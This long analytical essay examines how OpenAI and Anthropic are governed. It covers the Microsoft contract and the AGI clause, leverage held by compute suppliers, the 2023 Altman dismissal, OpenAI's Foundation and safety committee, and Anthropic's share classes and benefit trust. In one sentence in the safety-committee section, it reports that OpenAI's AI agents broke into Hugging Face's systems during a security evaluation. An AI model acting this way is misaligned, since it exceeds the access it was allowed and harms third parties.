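Under OpenAI's original contract with Microsoft, Microsoft had no rights to technology developed after OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI's own board was to decide when that had happened. This AGI clause gave a board controlled by a nonprofit a way to keep the most powerful systems from OpenAI's largest investor. It also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

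The October 2025 agreement weakened the clause. Microsoft gained rights to technology developed after AGI, and an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. According to a summary by Lockwood, Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, which made it easier for OpenAI to make suppliers compete for its business.

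In early 2026, OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's AI chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Exclusive rights give a supplier leverage at this point, when the developer wants to sell through another company. If Microsoft had sued and won, OpenAI could have lost access to Amazon's customers and part of Amazon's investment.

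The April 2026 agreement removed most of this leverage. OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now serve customers through any cloud provider and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) read this phrase as the end of the AGI clause, which the two companies had described as unchanged two months earlier. Microsoft gave up exclusivity, but a declaration of AGI could no longer end its licence or the payments it received.

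OpenAI gained commercial freedom but lost a safeguard, because it can no longer use the contract to withhold technology from Microsoft before 2032 if it believes it has built AGI. The announcement does not specify whether the licence covers models that OpenAI has decided not to release.

The revenue share gives Microsoft a direct interest in OpenAI's releases, though no power to order one. At a rate of 20%, a delay that cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales would cost Microsoft $200 million. A cap is a good defence because the supplier's interest in further sales ends once the developer has paid the full amount. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) relays the reported limit, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion in sales at 20%. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* estimates that the cap will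 save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030, which implies payments of about $135 billion without it.

### Why suppliers may hold back

Compute suppliers compete for AI developers' business. Anthropic rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and OpenAI has added Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon to its original supplier, Microsoft. A supplier that demanded an unsafe release would risk losing future orders to one that did not. This competition protects developers less in the short term, because the other suppliers may have no spare chips and Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments. It protects them more in negotiations over capacity that no one has built yet.

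The suppliers also depend on the developers. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and that OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes how much of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI. The investor in Weiss's example can walk away without losing anything, but if Microsoft cut OpenAI off, it would lose OpenAI's payments and its stake would fall in value.

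Suppliers' dependence on developers makes extreme threats less believable, but gives suppliers more reason to apply milder pressure. A cloud provider that has built data centres for one developer badly wants that developer's sales to grow. It can offer scarce chips on better terms to a developer that expands quickly, without mentioning safety. Sweezy (2026) reports in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that Microsoft is reducing its dependence on OpenAI by building its own frontier models. If those models become good enough to replace OpenAI's, Microsoft will have less to lose from a dispute.

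There is little public evidence that suppliers have used most of these rights to change a safety decision. Zinner likewise notes that the existence of such rights in Anthropic's contracts does not show that anyone has used them to apply pressure. The Musk trial did reveal an attempt to influence who sat on OpenAI's board. After the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Nadella objected to two possible directors because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. One person he suggested, the former Gates Foundation chief Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later became a director.

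That episode became public only through a lawsuit two and a half years later. Anthropic has blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, and a supplier can make a demand by phone rather than in writing. A developer may also shorten a round of testing because it expects a supplier to complain. The supplier then doesn't have to make a threat, so there will be no record of one.

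## OpenAI: foundation control and the dismissal of November 2023

In November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. They reinstated him five days later, after investors had lobbied for his return and about nine in ten employees had threatened to leave. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff.

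### A nonprofit with investors

OpenAI's founders wrote their distrust of profit into its 2015 certificate of incorporation, under which the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person" (quoted in Latsonas). In a 2017 interview, Altman said, "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole."

By 2019 donations were falling far short of what OpenAI wanted to spend, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter describe in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* how little power those investors had. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and chose their own successors. They had no duty to earn a return, and only a minority of them could hold a financial interest in the business. The subsidiary advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

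It also capped their returns at up to 100 times their investment, with any surplus going to the nonprofit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calculates that under the full 100-fold cap, Microsoft could have made $1.3 trillion on its $13 billion investment.

The need for capital also strained this design in a less obvious way. OpenAI moved its employees into the subsidiary and gave them shares, because startups rarely have enough cash to pay scarce engineers what they could earn elsewhere. Microsoft, which supplied the computing power, also received a stake. As a result, the employees and the supplier OpenAI most needed to keep stood to profit greatly from its growth, while most of the directors above them would gain nothing.

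### Five days in November

On the morning of Friday, November 17, the nonprofit had six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive, and the researchers Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. At noon, on a video call without Brockman, the board told Altman it was dismissing him as chief executive and director. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day.

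The board's public statement said Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Journalists later reported some, including that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened and that Altman had clashed with Toner over a research paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Fried and Reiter conclude that worries about safety were at least part of the motive, though they allow that the directors may simply have disliked Altman.

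Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has since given the board's stated reason more weight. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. They have an obvious interest in defending their decision, but they were speaking under oath. A board that cannot trust what its chief executive tells it has a problem even if they agree about AI, and it also cannot judge whether the company is being careful. Much of the coverage in 2023 had instead treated the dismissal as a fight between people who feared AI and people who wanted to sell it.

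By Saturday, November 18, Microsoft and other investors were pressing the board to bring Altman back, and OpenAI's senior managers were negotiating for his return. At one point in the dispute, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. This was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's legal duties, but alarming to anyone whose job and savings depended on the company.

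On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the livestreaming site Twitch, and told staff in a memo that it stood by its decision to dismiss Altman. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.

On November 20, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal three days earlier and now publicly regretted it.

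The board gave in on November 22, and Altman became chief executive again, although he did not rejoin the board until March 2024. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, a right it later gave up.

### Microsoft, the other investors and the staff

Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary but could not vote to reverse the dismissal, and it learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. It expressed confidence in Murati's team in public while pushing for Altman's return in private. Its offer of jobs to everyone at OpenAI probably mattered more than its lobbying. OpenAI's engineers could have found work at many companies, but few of those companies could have hired them all at once, and Microsoft already had the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's share price had fallen on the news of the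 dismissal, which gave it a reason to want the matter settled quickly.

The other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, also campaigned for Altman. They had less leverage over the directors, but they could put pressure on employees, who were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites reports that investors were pulling out of such sales and considering valuing OpenAI's shares at zero. Most directors would have lost no money of their own if the sale collapsed, but employees could have lost a great deal, so investors could put pressure on the board through them.

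The employees' threat to leave was the one the board could not withstand, because OpenAI could not have developed its models or looked after its customers if 91% of its staff had left. Microsoft made that threat easier to carry out, since the staff would otherwise have had to scatter among many employers. If the staff had stayed, Microsoft would have gained Altman, Brockman and a few colleagues, and OpenAI could have carried on under Shear.

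### Did the staff act as investors?

The Harvard Law Review chapter starts from "amoral drift", a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about how companies lose their social purpose. In this theory, a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable by abandoning that purpose. Small shareholders know that one vote will not decide the outcome, so they sell even if they dislike the plan. Boards that want to avoid a takeover abandon the social purpose themselves.

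OpenAI had blocked that route, because no bidder could buy control of a nonprofit, but the chapter argues that it left another open. Employees and suppliers who own shares want the price to rise, as outside investors do, but they can also cripple the company by leaving. The chapter calls them **superstakeholders**. Employees elsewhere often have reason to resist a drive for profit, since it can mean lower wages and layoffs. AI engineers have less to fear from either because other employers are eager to hire them.

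In February 2024, Thrive completed a purchase of staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. At that price, a holding previously worth $1 million would have risen to about $2.8 million. Employees with shares had good reason to want the dispute over before the buyers withdrew.

The chapter describes its account of motives as speculation, and two other explanations also fit the events. One is loyalty to Altman. Brockman resigned within hours, before the staff letter or Microsoft's offer, and Murati, who had briefly replaced Altman, signed the letter demanding his return. The other is distrust of the board. The letter also demanded that the directors resign, which would have been unnecessary if the signatories had only wanted Altman back. The directors had given no evidence for their stated reason for dismissing him and had appointed two chief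 executives in three days, and one director had contemplated the company's destruction.

Money alone does not explain the letter well. If the employees had carried out their threat, they would have lost most of the value of their OpenAI shares unless Microsoft compensated them. The threat made financial sense if they expected the board to back down or thought the shares were already close to worthless. Some of the 700 signatories had probably joined too recently to have large holdings, and may have signed because they feared for their jobs or because their colleagues were signing.

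Lasting loyalty doesn't explain everything either. Murati and Sutskever both left later to found competing companies.

The three motives are hard to separate because Altman's return satisfied all of them. Share ownership probably made the revolt larger and faster, but there is no good evidence that it was the main cause. The chapter's warning holds either way, because a board that plans to sacrifice profit for safety needs staff who will stay when their shares fall, and the way OpenAI paid its staff made it harder to keep them.

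### The October 2025 structure

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to remove the cap on profits and turn the nonprofit into a large shareholder that no longer controlled the company. SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI complained of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025). By then it had talked to the attorneys general of California and Delaware and abandoned the plan to end the nonprofit's control.

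OpenAI removed its profit cap. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation. The main terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The company's charter also gives shareholders a limited right to remove directors.

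| Power | Who holds it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the company's directors | The Foundation's board | Lasts as long as the Foundation keeps its special Class N shares |
| Remove the company's directors | The Foundation's board, or holders of two-thirds of the other shares' votes | The other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in 12 months |
| Stop a model's release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI has not published the full scope of this power |
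| Change the mission or sell the company | The company, with the Foundation's written approval | The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it approves |

The shareholders' power to remove directors is weak. Right after the restructuring, Microsoft held about 36% of the shares that the Foundation didn't own. If each share carried one vote, the other holders could not reach the required two-thirds without Microsoft. New share issues have probably diluted Microsoft's stake since, but removal without its support would still need nearly every other vote. Even if shareholders removed a director, the Foundation could choose the replacement. OpenAI's investors have no equivalent of the supermajority vote that can end the powers of Anthropic's trust.

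A bigger question is whether the Foundation is independent of the company it controls. At first the two boards had the same members, except that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, sat only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI defended the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The agreement with California required at least one more Foundation-only director within a year. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, counts 2 Foundation-only directors out of 11 and calls this the bare minimum.

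Directors who sit on both the foundation's and the company's boards have different duties in each role. They may weigh the mission against shareholders' interests only when acting as company directors, and only on matters other than safety and security. California requires them to take annual training on the difference. It also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

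*OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards in July 2026. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's website features both men's companies as customers. This does not disqualify them, but the head of a company that uses OpenAI's products may not be the best person to decide whether to withhold a product.

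### How the safety committee has used its powers

The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or stop a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the same information as the directors.

When the attorneys general announced these terms, the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett told KPBS (2025) that they envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. But Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

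Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said it had met no pushback. His testimony is the best evidence so far that the veto works, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A week's delay to finish a test would be far less damaging to OpenAI than a delay that might bring investors and staff into conflict with the board again.

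The committee also appears to have few resources. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation. The committee could not have prevented this by blocking a release, because the models were still in testing. Its remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

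Christiano joined both the Foundation's board and the committee. While at OpenAI, which he left in 2021, he helped develop one of the main methods for training language models. When he was appointed, he wrote that he saw a significant near-term risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

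### Can protected directors do too much?

Most critics worry that mission guardians will give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter also worry that guardians whom investors cannot remove may take drastic action that hurts both investors and the mission, because such guardians have no employer to satisfy and no reliable measure of success.

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board with a majority of independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors were to protect the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled its finances and operations. Any disagreements stayed private for about two decades.

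In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, arguing that selling ice cream in Israel was inconsistent with the company's values. Several American states sold Unilever securities in protest, and lawsuits followed. Gioino reports that Unilever lost $20–26 billion in market value over the following months, although the fall may have had several causes. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel permanently, which left the sales the directors opposed more secure than before they acted.

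Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors dismissed Altman partly because they thought he was unsafe, and the dismissal nearly wiped out the investors' stakes. Altman returned to lead the company, and most of those directors and several safety-minded researchers left.

The comparison is useful, but its OpenAI half can be read differently. The episode hurt OpenAI's investors for about a week, and Thrive then bought shares at nearly three times the previous year's valuation. The directors held out for only five days, so the episode is at least as good an example of guardians who could not resist pressure. It is also hard to know whether the attempt made OpenAI less safe. Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway, and a board that kept a chief executive it believed was misleading it would have had its own problems.

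The Ben & Jerry's directors were also less secure than they had seemed. In late 2025 the brand's new owner introduced a nine-year term limit that forced out the chair and two others. The rest of the independent directors then resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. The ousted directors have challenged the changes in court. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have only two cases of fully protected guardians. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

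Other companies have done well under similar control, including the chocolate maker Hershey, controlled by a charitable trust, and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, controlled by a foundation. Fried and Reiter argue that these owners need profits to pay for a school, medical research and other causes, so they want much the same thing as other shareholders. OpenAI's Foundation, however, may have to stop a profitable product to fulfil its purpose.

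That difference still exists but is smaller than it was in 2023. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, and the Foundation's directors decide which causes receive the money. Fried and Reiter think this could make the directors less willing to give up profit. They doubt that the present directors will repeat the events of 2023, partly because the previous directors learned that the engineers could leave. On their evidence, the more likely danger for now is that the directors will do too little.

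### Does the legal form protect the wrong decisions?

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (2026; abstract on LexBlog), Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations now protect OpenAI's directors when they move away from its mission. Delaware designed this corporate form for businesses that wanted to add a social purpose, and its rules protect directors who give up some profit for that purpose. OpenAI started with a social purpose and added the pursuit of profit later.

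Suppose OpenAI's directors had $1 billion to spend either on free access to AI in poor countries or on a product for advertisers. When the nonprofit's mission governed everything, directors who chose the advertising product would have had to explain how it served humanity, perhaps by funding research. Directors of a public benefit corporation can say that they weighed the mission against shareholders' interests and chose the advertising product. Even if they failed the lenient legal test for such decisions, a clause in the company's charter would generally spare them damages unless they had a conflict of interest.

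The best reply is that OpenAI's charter forbids this balancing on safety and security, so Goldblatt's argument applies mainly to other decisions, such as pricing, advertising and access. The Foundation also remains a nonprofit supervised by two attorneys general, although such offices often have too few staff to watch a company closely.

Fried and Reiter worry that the lenient rules could hurt investors, while Goldblatt worries that the same rules could hurt the mission. Both concerns are reasonable, because the law gives directors wide discretion to favor either one. Who chooses the directors therefore matters more than the wording of the balancing test, and at OpenAI the existing Foundation directors choose them.

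Goldblatt also doubts that any formal veto can deal with commercial pressure that builds gradually and never produces a single decision for a committee to review. He thinks a company's structure can make failure visible and give it serious consequences, but cannot prevent it. California's right to advance notice, for example, would alert the state to an attempt to rewrite the mission, but not to a gradual decline in the quality of testing.

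### The verdict and the planned listing

Musk's lawsuit might have forced OpenAI to revisit its 2025 structure. He accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission by working with Microsoft to make money from its technology. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, which left the structure in place.

When OpenAI filed for its stock market listing that June, it had not decided when to list (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). Altman said in September that the company would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). By December 1, the listing was expected in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). OpenAI had also lowered its private fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion because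 investors had shown less interest than it expected.

A listing would not in itself end the Foundation's control, since only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares. Employees could sell shares on the open market without waiting for Thrive or another investor to arrange a purchase, so a few large buyers would lose their influence over them. But if a safety delay lowered the share price, employees would also see the value of their own shares fall the same day.

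Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 terms. Ending the California agreement requires the written consent of both sides.

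## Anthropic: the trust, the founders' share and the limits on outside investors

Outside investors own far more of Anthropic than its founders do, but they cannot elect any directors while the seven co-founders vote together. The founders control three of the seven board seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, fills the other four. If Anthropic decides to withhold a dangerous model, this arrangement protects that decision from stock market pressure. The protection is weaker if the founders themselves want to release the model, because they may be able to overrule the trust with the staff's support.

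### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's prospectus sets out five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public; the founders also own some | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (the Founder LLC) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
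| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four directors |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote elects three directors and decides most other matters put to shareholders. Class F is a single share that Anthropic cannot dilute by issuing more stock. However many Class A shares the public buys, their holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to the prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg.

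The seven directors oversee the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is also a founder and a director. Executives and staff decide how to build, price and release Claude. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the founders' 50.1% to the trust's board majority, because they are not shares of the same vote. The founders can win every general vote and still have only three directors.

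Outside investors had slightly more power before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the earlier charter, explains that holders of voting preferred shares, which companies typically issue to early investors, elected one director. Holders of common shares elected two, and the trust elected four. The investors' director had some say over new share issues that would dilute existing holders. Under the new rules, the founders control that seat and two others.

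Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control in September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Investors in technology companies often accept such terms. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. The higher returns may only mean that founders of promising companies can demand more votes.

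### When the founders disagree or leave

Besides Dario Amodei, the Founder LLC includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair. Popular AI lists the other five members as Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. A majority of the members who remain decides how to cast the Class F votes. If there is no majority, the Class F votes are generally cast in proportion to the Class A votes.

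The seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains. A deadlock becomes more likely if one founder leaves, because the other six could split three to three. If that happened in a board election and 70% of Class A votes backed a candidate nominated by outside investors, the founders' share would also split 70–30 and the candidate would win. Investors could take all three general seats this way, but the trust would still have the other four.

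The founders' Class A shares would count in such an election. Each founder owns about 240 million, and together they probably hold 14–15% of the class. Dario Amodei also controls the votes of two charities that own shares. Rijo reports that the charities cannot revoke this arrangement, so a founder can give shares to charity without necessarily giving up the votes attached to them.

The founders' share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Five founders would therefore have to leave before the public could elect three directors on its own. The partners' non-voting shares would matter more then, because an unaffiliated buyer of Google's whole stake would have about 17% of the general vote.

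The trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that the trust will run it after that.

### Who the trustees are and what they can do

The trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant at the time of the final prospectus. According to Zinner, existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. Neither the founders nor outside investors vote on who becomes a trustee.

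The trustees receive no shares but earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Their chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Another trustee, Richard Fontaine, heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. The trust added the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs in October, as the company prepared to go public (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

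All four trustees have run or advised important institutions, but none is mainly known for research on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That could matter in a dispute over whether a model is safe, because the trustees would depend heavily on experts, many of whom work for Anthropic.

The trust's main power is choosing directors for four of the seven board seats. The board's nominating committee and a staff vote can keep the trust's candidate out of one of those four, so the trust can fill only three seats entirely on its own.

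Blocking one candidate could deprive the trust of its majority, at least until it found someone acceptable. If the fourth seat stayed empty and the board split between the trust's directors and the founders', the vote would be tied at three each. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, unless he had a conflict of interest. Nasdaq also treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which lets it do without an independent nominating committee.

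Reports differ on whether the trust can stop decisions directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Popular AI points out that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. The two accounts are compatible for most decisions, because the trust can act through directors it elects and can remove. Anthropic's safety policy also requires the trust's approval in one narrow case, when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on risks that other developers' systems already pose.

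Trustees need to know about a decision before they can influence it. The earlier charter entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or selling a majority of the company's shares, which would help it stop a sale of the company or its technology. But the trustees would have to rely on executives and directors to tell them if a manager had shortened a safety test to meet a launch date.

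The trustees also comment publicly at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company plans to publish a new report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires.

### From one seat to a majority

Anthropic created the trust's special shares in 2023, as it closed a funding round. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the purpose was to give directors the right incentives to balance profit and public benefit in decisions with consequences "far beyond Anthropic". The trust's power was meant to grow, and it controlled one of five board seats when Pasricha described the company's leadership in *The People With Power at AI Pioneer Anthropic*.

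The trust took almost three years to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. In February 2026, a new charter gave it the right to elect four of the seven directors. Its appointees became the majority on April 14, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

The majority lasted about five weeks. Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trust had chosen, left the board on May 22, probably because of a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on October 7, which left three directors on each side and the chief executive with the deciding vote. The vacancy supports critics' complaint that the trust was slow to use its powers. The trust had a strong reason to fill the seat quickly, although finding a qualified director without ties to Anthropic's suppliers, customers or rivals may take months.

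Critics also objected that the trust's rules were secret. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic was citing the trust as evidence that it could put safety above profit, while withholding the terms on which shareholders could overrule the trust. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim, and some of the details the company had released suggested that shareholders could change or abolish the trust, though the post did not prove that the trust was powerless.

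In October 2026, the analyst loops was still calling on Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might affect how the trust chose directors. Bilanz also complained about secrecy on October 22. Four days later, Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its prospectus. This resolved the complaint about the trust agreement, but by then the trust had existed for more than three years and Anthropic had raised $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's count.

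### Can investors remove the trust?

From the start, Anthropic's structure let a very large majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the trust's designers, called this "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". The required majority would grow over time because the designers expected Anthropic to need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

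Reports before the listing put the threshold for removal at 85% of voting power, but the charter of that period contained no such rule. The charter, as loops found, allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. The removal rule therefore had to be in the trust agreement.

Some power to overrule the trust appears to have survived the listing. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as allowing the founders to do so together with the employees. The 85% figure dates from before the founders' share existed, so it may not describe the current rule. But outside investors could not realistically meet an 85% threshold today, whichever shares counted towards it:

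| What counts towards 85% | Most that everyone except the founders could gather | Could they reach 85%? |
|---|---|---|
| General votes, including the founders' share | About 43% | No |
| Class A shares only | About 85–86% | Only if almost every holder agreed |
| All shares with a claim on profits | About 91% | Only with both Amazon and Google |

These figures are estimated from the ownership stakes in the prospectus and count employees' shares as outside investors' shares. The 91% in the last row includes nearly 5% that belongs to Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund. Without the fund, the figure falls to about 86%, and even a small investor could defeat the proposal by abstaining.

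If Mowshowitz's reading is right, outside investors have even less influence than the table suggests, because the power to overrule the trust belongs to the founders and staff. This could change if the founders' share lapsed. Under a rule based on general votes, public shareholders could then overrule the trust if they were nearly unanimous, although they rarely are in large shareholder votes.

Fried and Reiter's analysis needs updating because they wrote it in May 2026, about four months before news of the founders' share. Fortune (2026) reported that they considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could remove the trust's control. They wanted investors to have this power in case the people guarding a company's mission did something destructive, as they believe the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's did.

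The founders now control whether the trustees can be removed. If the founders support the trustees, investors have no way to remove them and are in much the same position as investors at OpenAI. If the founders oppose the trustees, removal may be easier than it was before, because seven colleagues and their employees can organise a vote much faster than thousands of shareholders can.

### If Anthropic withheld a profitable model

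Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that would earn billions of dollars, decides it is too dangerous and postpones its release indefinitely. The share price falls from the offering price of $83 to $41.50. Amazon loses about $110 billion on paper and Google about $100 billion, and investors demand the release.

Public shareholders could vote against the three directors elected by the general vote, but the founders would outvote them. Public shareholders could also sell their shares to other investors. This would take no cash out of Anthropic, though a low share price would make it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

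Amazon and Google could not vote on the matter. Their contracts would give them more leverage, because Google can defer some of its promised money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Anthropic has enough cash to refuse their demands for years.

A bidder might offer to buy the company at the reduced price and release the model. Buying every Class A share would give the bidder only 49.9% of the general vote. A merger would normally need board approval and a majority of the general vote, so the bidder would have to persuade the founders and at least one director chosen by the trust. For the same reason, investors could not end Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation on their own.

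#### Lawsuits

Investors could argue in court that the directors had failed to balance profit against the public benefit. At the halved price, plaintiffs would together need about 48,200 shares to reach the $2 million threshold for a suit. The threshold depends on share ownership, not voting rights, so Amazon or Google could also sue.

They would probably lose, because Delaware law protects almost any decision by informed and disinterested directors. Minutes showing that the board had studied the test results and the cost of delay would be strong evidence that the directors were informed. The directors' own shares would not normally count as a conflict of interest, because under Delaware's statute, owning stock in a public benefit corporation does not by itself create one.

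The plaintiffs' best chance would be to show that the directors had not really made a decision, for example because they approved the delay without reading the evidence. Courts have little experience of such cases at this scale. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) noted that Anthropic was about to become the most valuable company ever to hold this status.

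People who bought shares in the offering could bring a different kind of suit, claiming that the prospectus misled them. If the share price fell by 50%, they could claim large losses. But the founders' letter in the prospectus warned that Anthropic might move more slowly for safety. The claim would be stronger if the company had known about the danger before the listing and concealed it.

Shareholders could also sue if Anthropic gave in and released the model. An advocacy group with $2 million could buy enough shares to bring a suit arguing that the board had neglected the public benefit, but the same lenient test would protect the directors.

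#### The people who could change the decision

The founders would be under the most pressure. Each would have lost about $10 billion on paper, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have been responsible for the release decision. He could reverse the decision without asking shareholders, unless the board stopped him.

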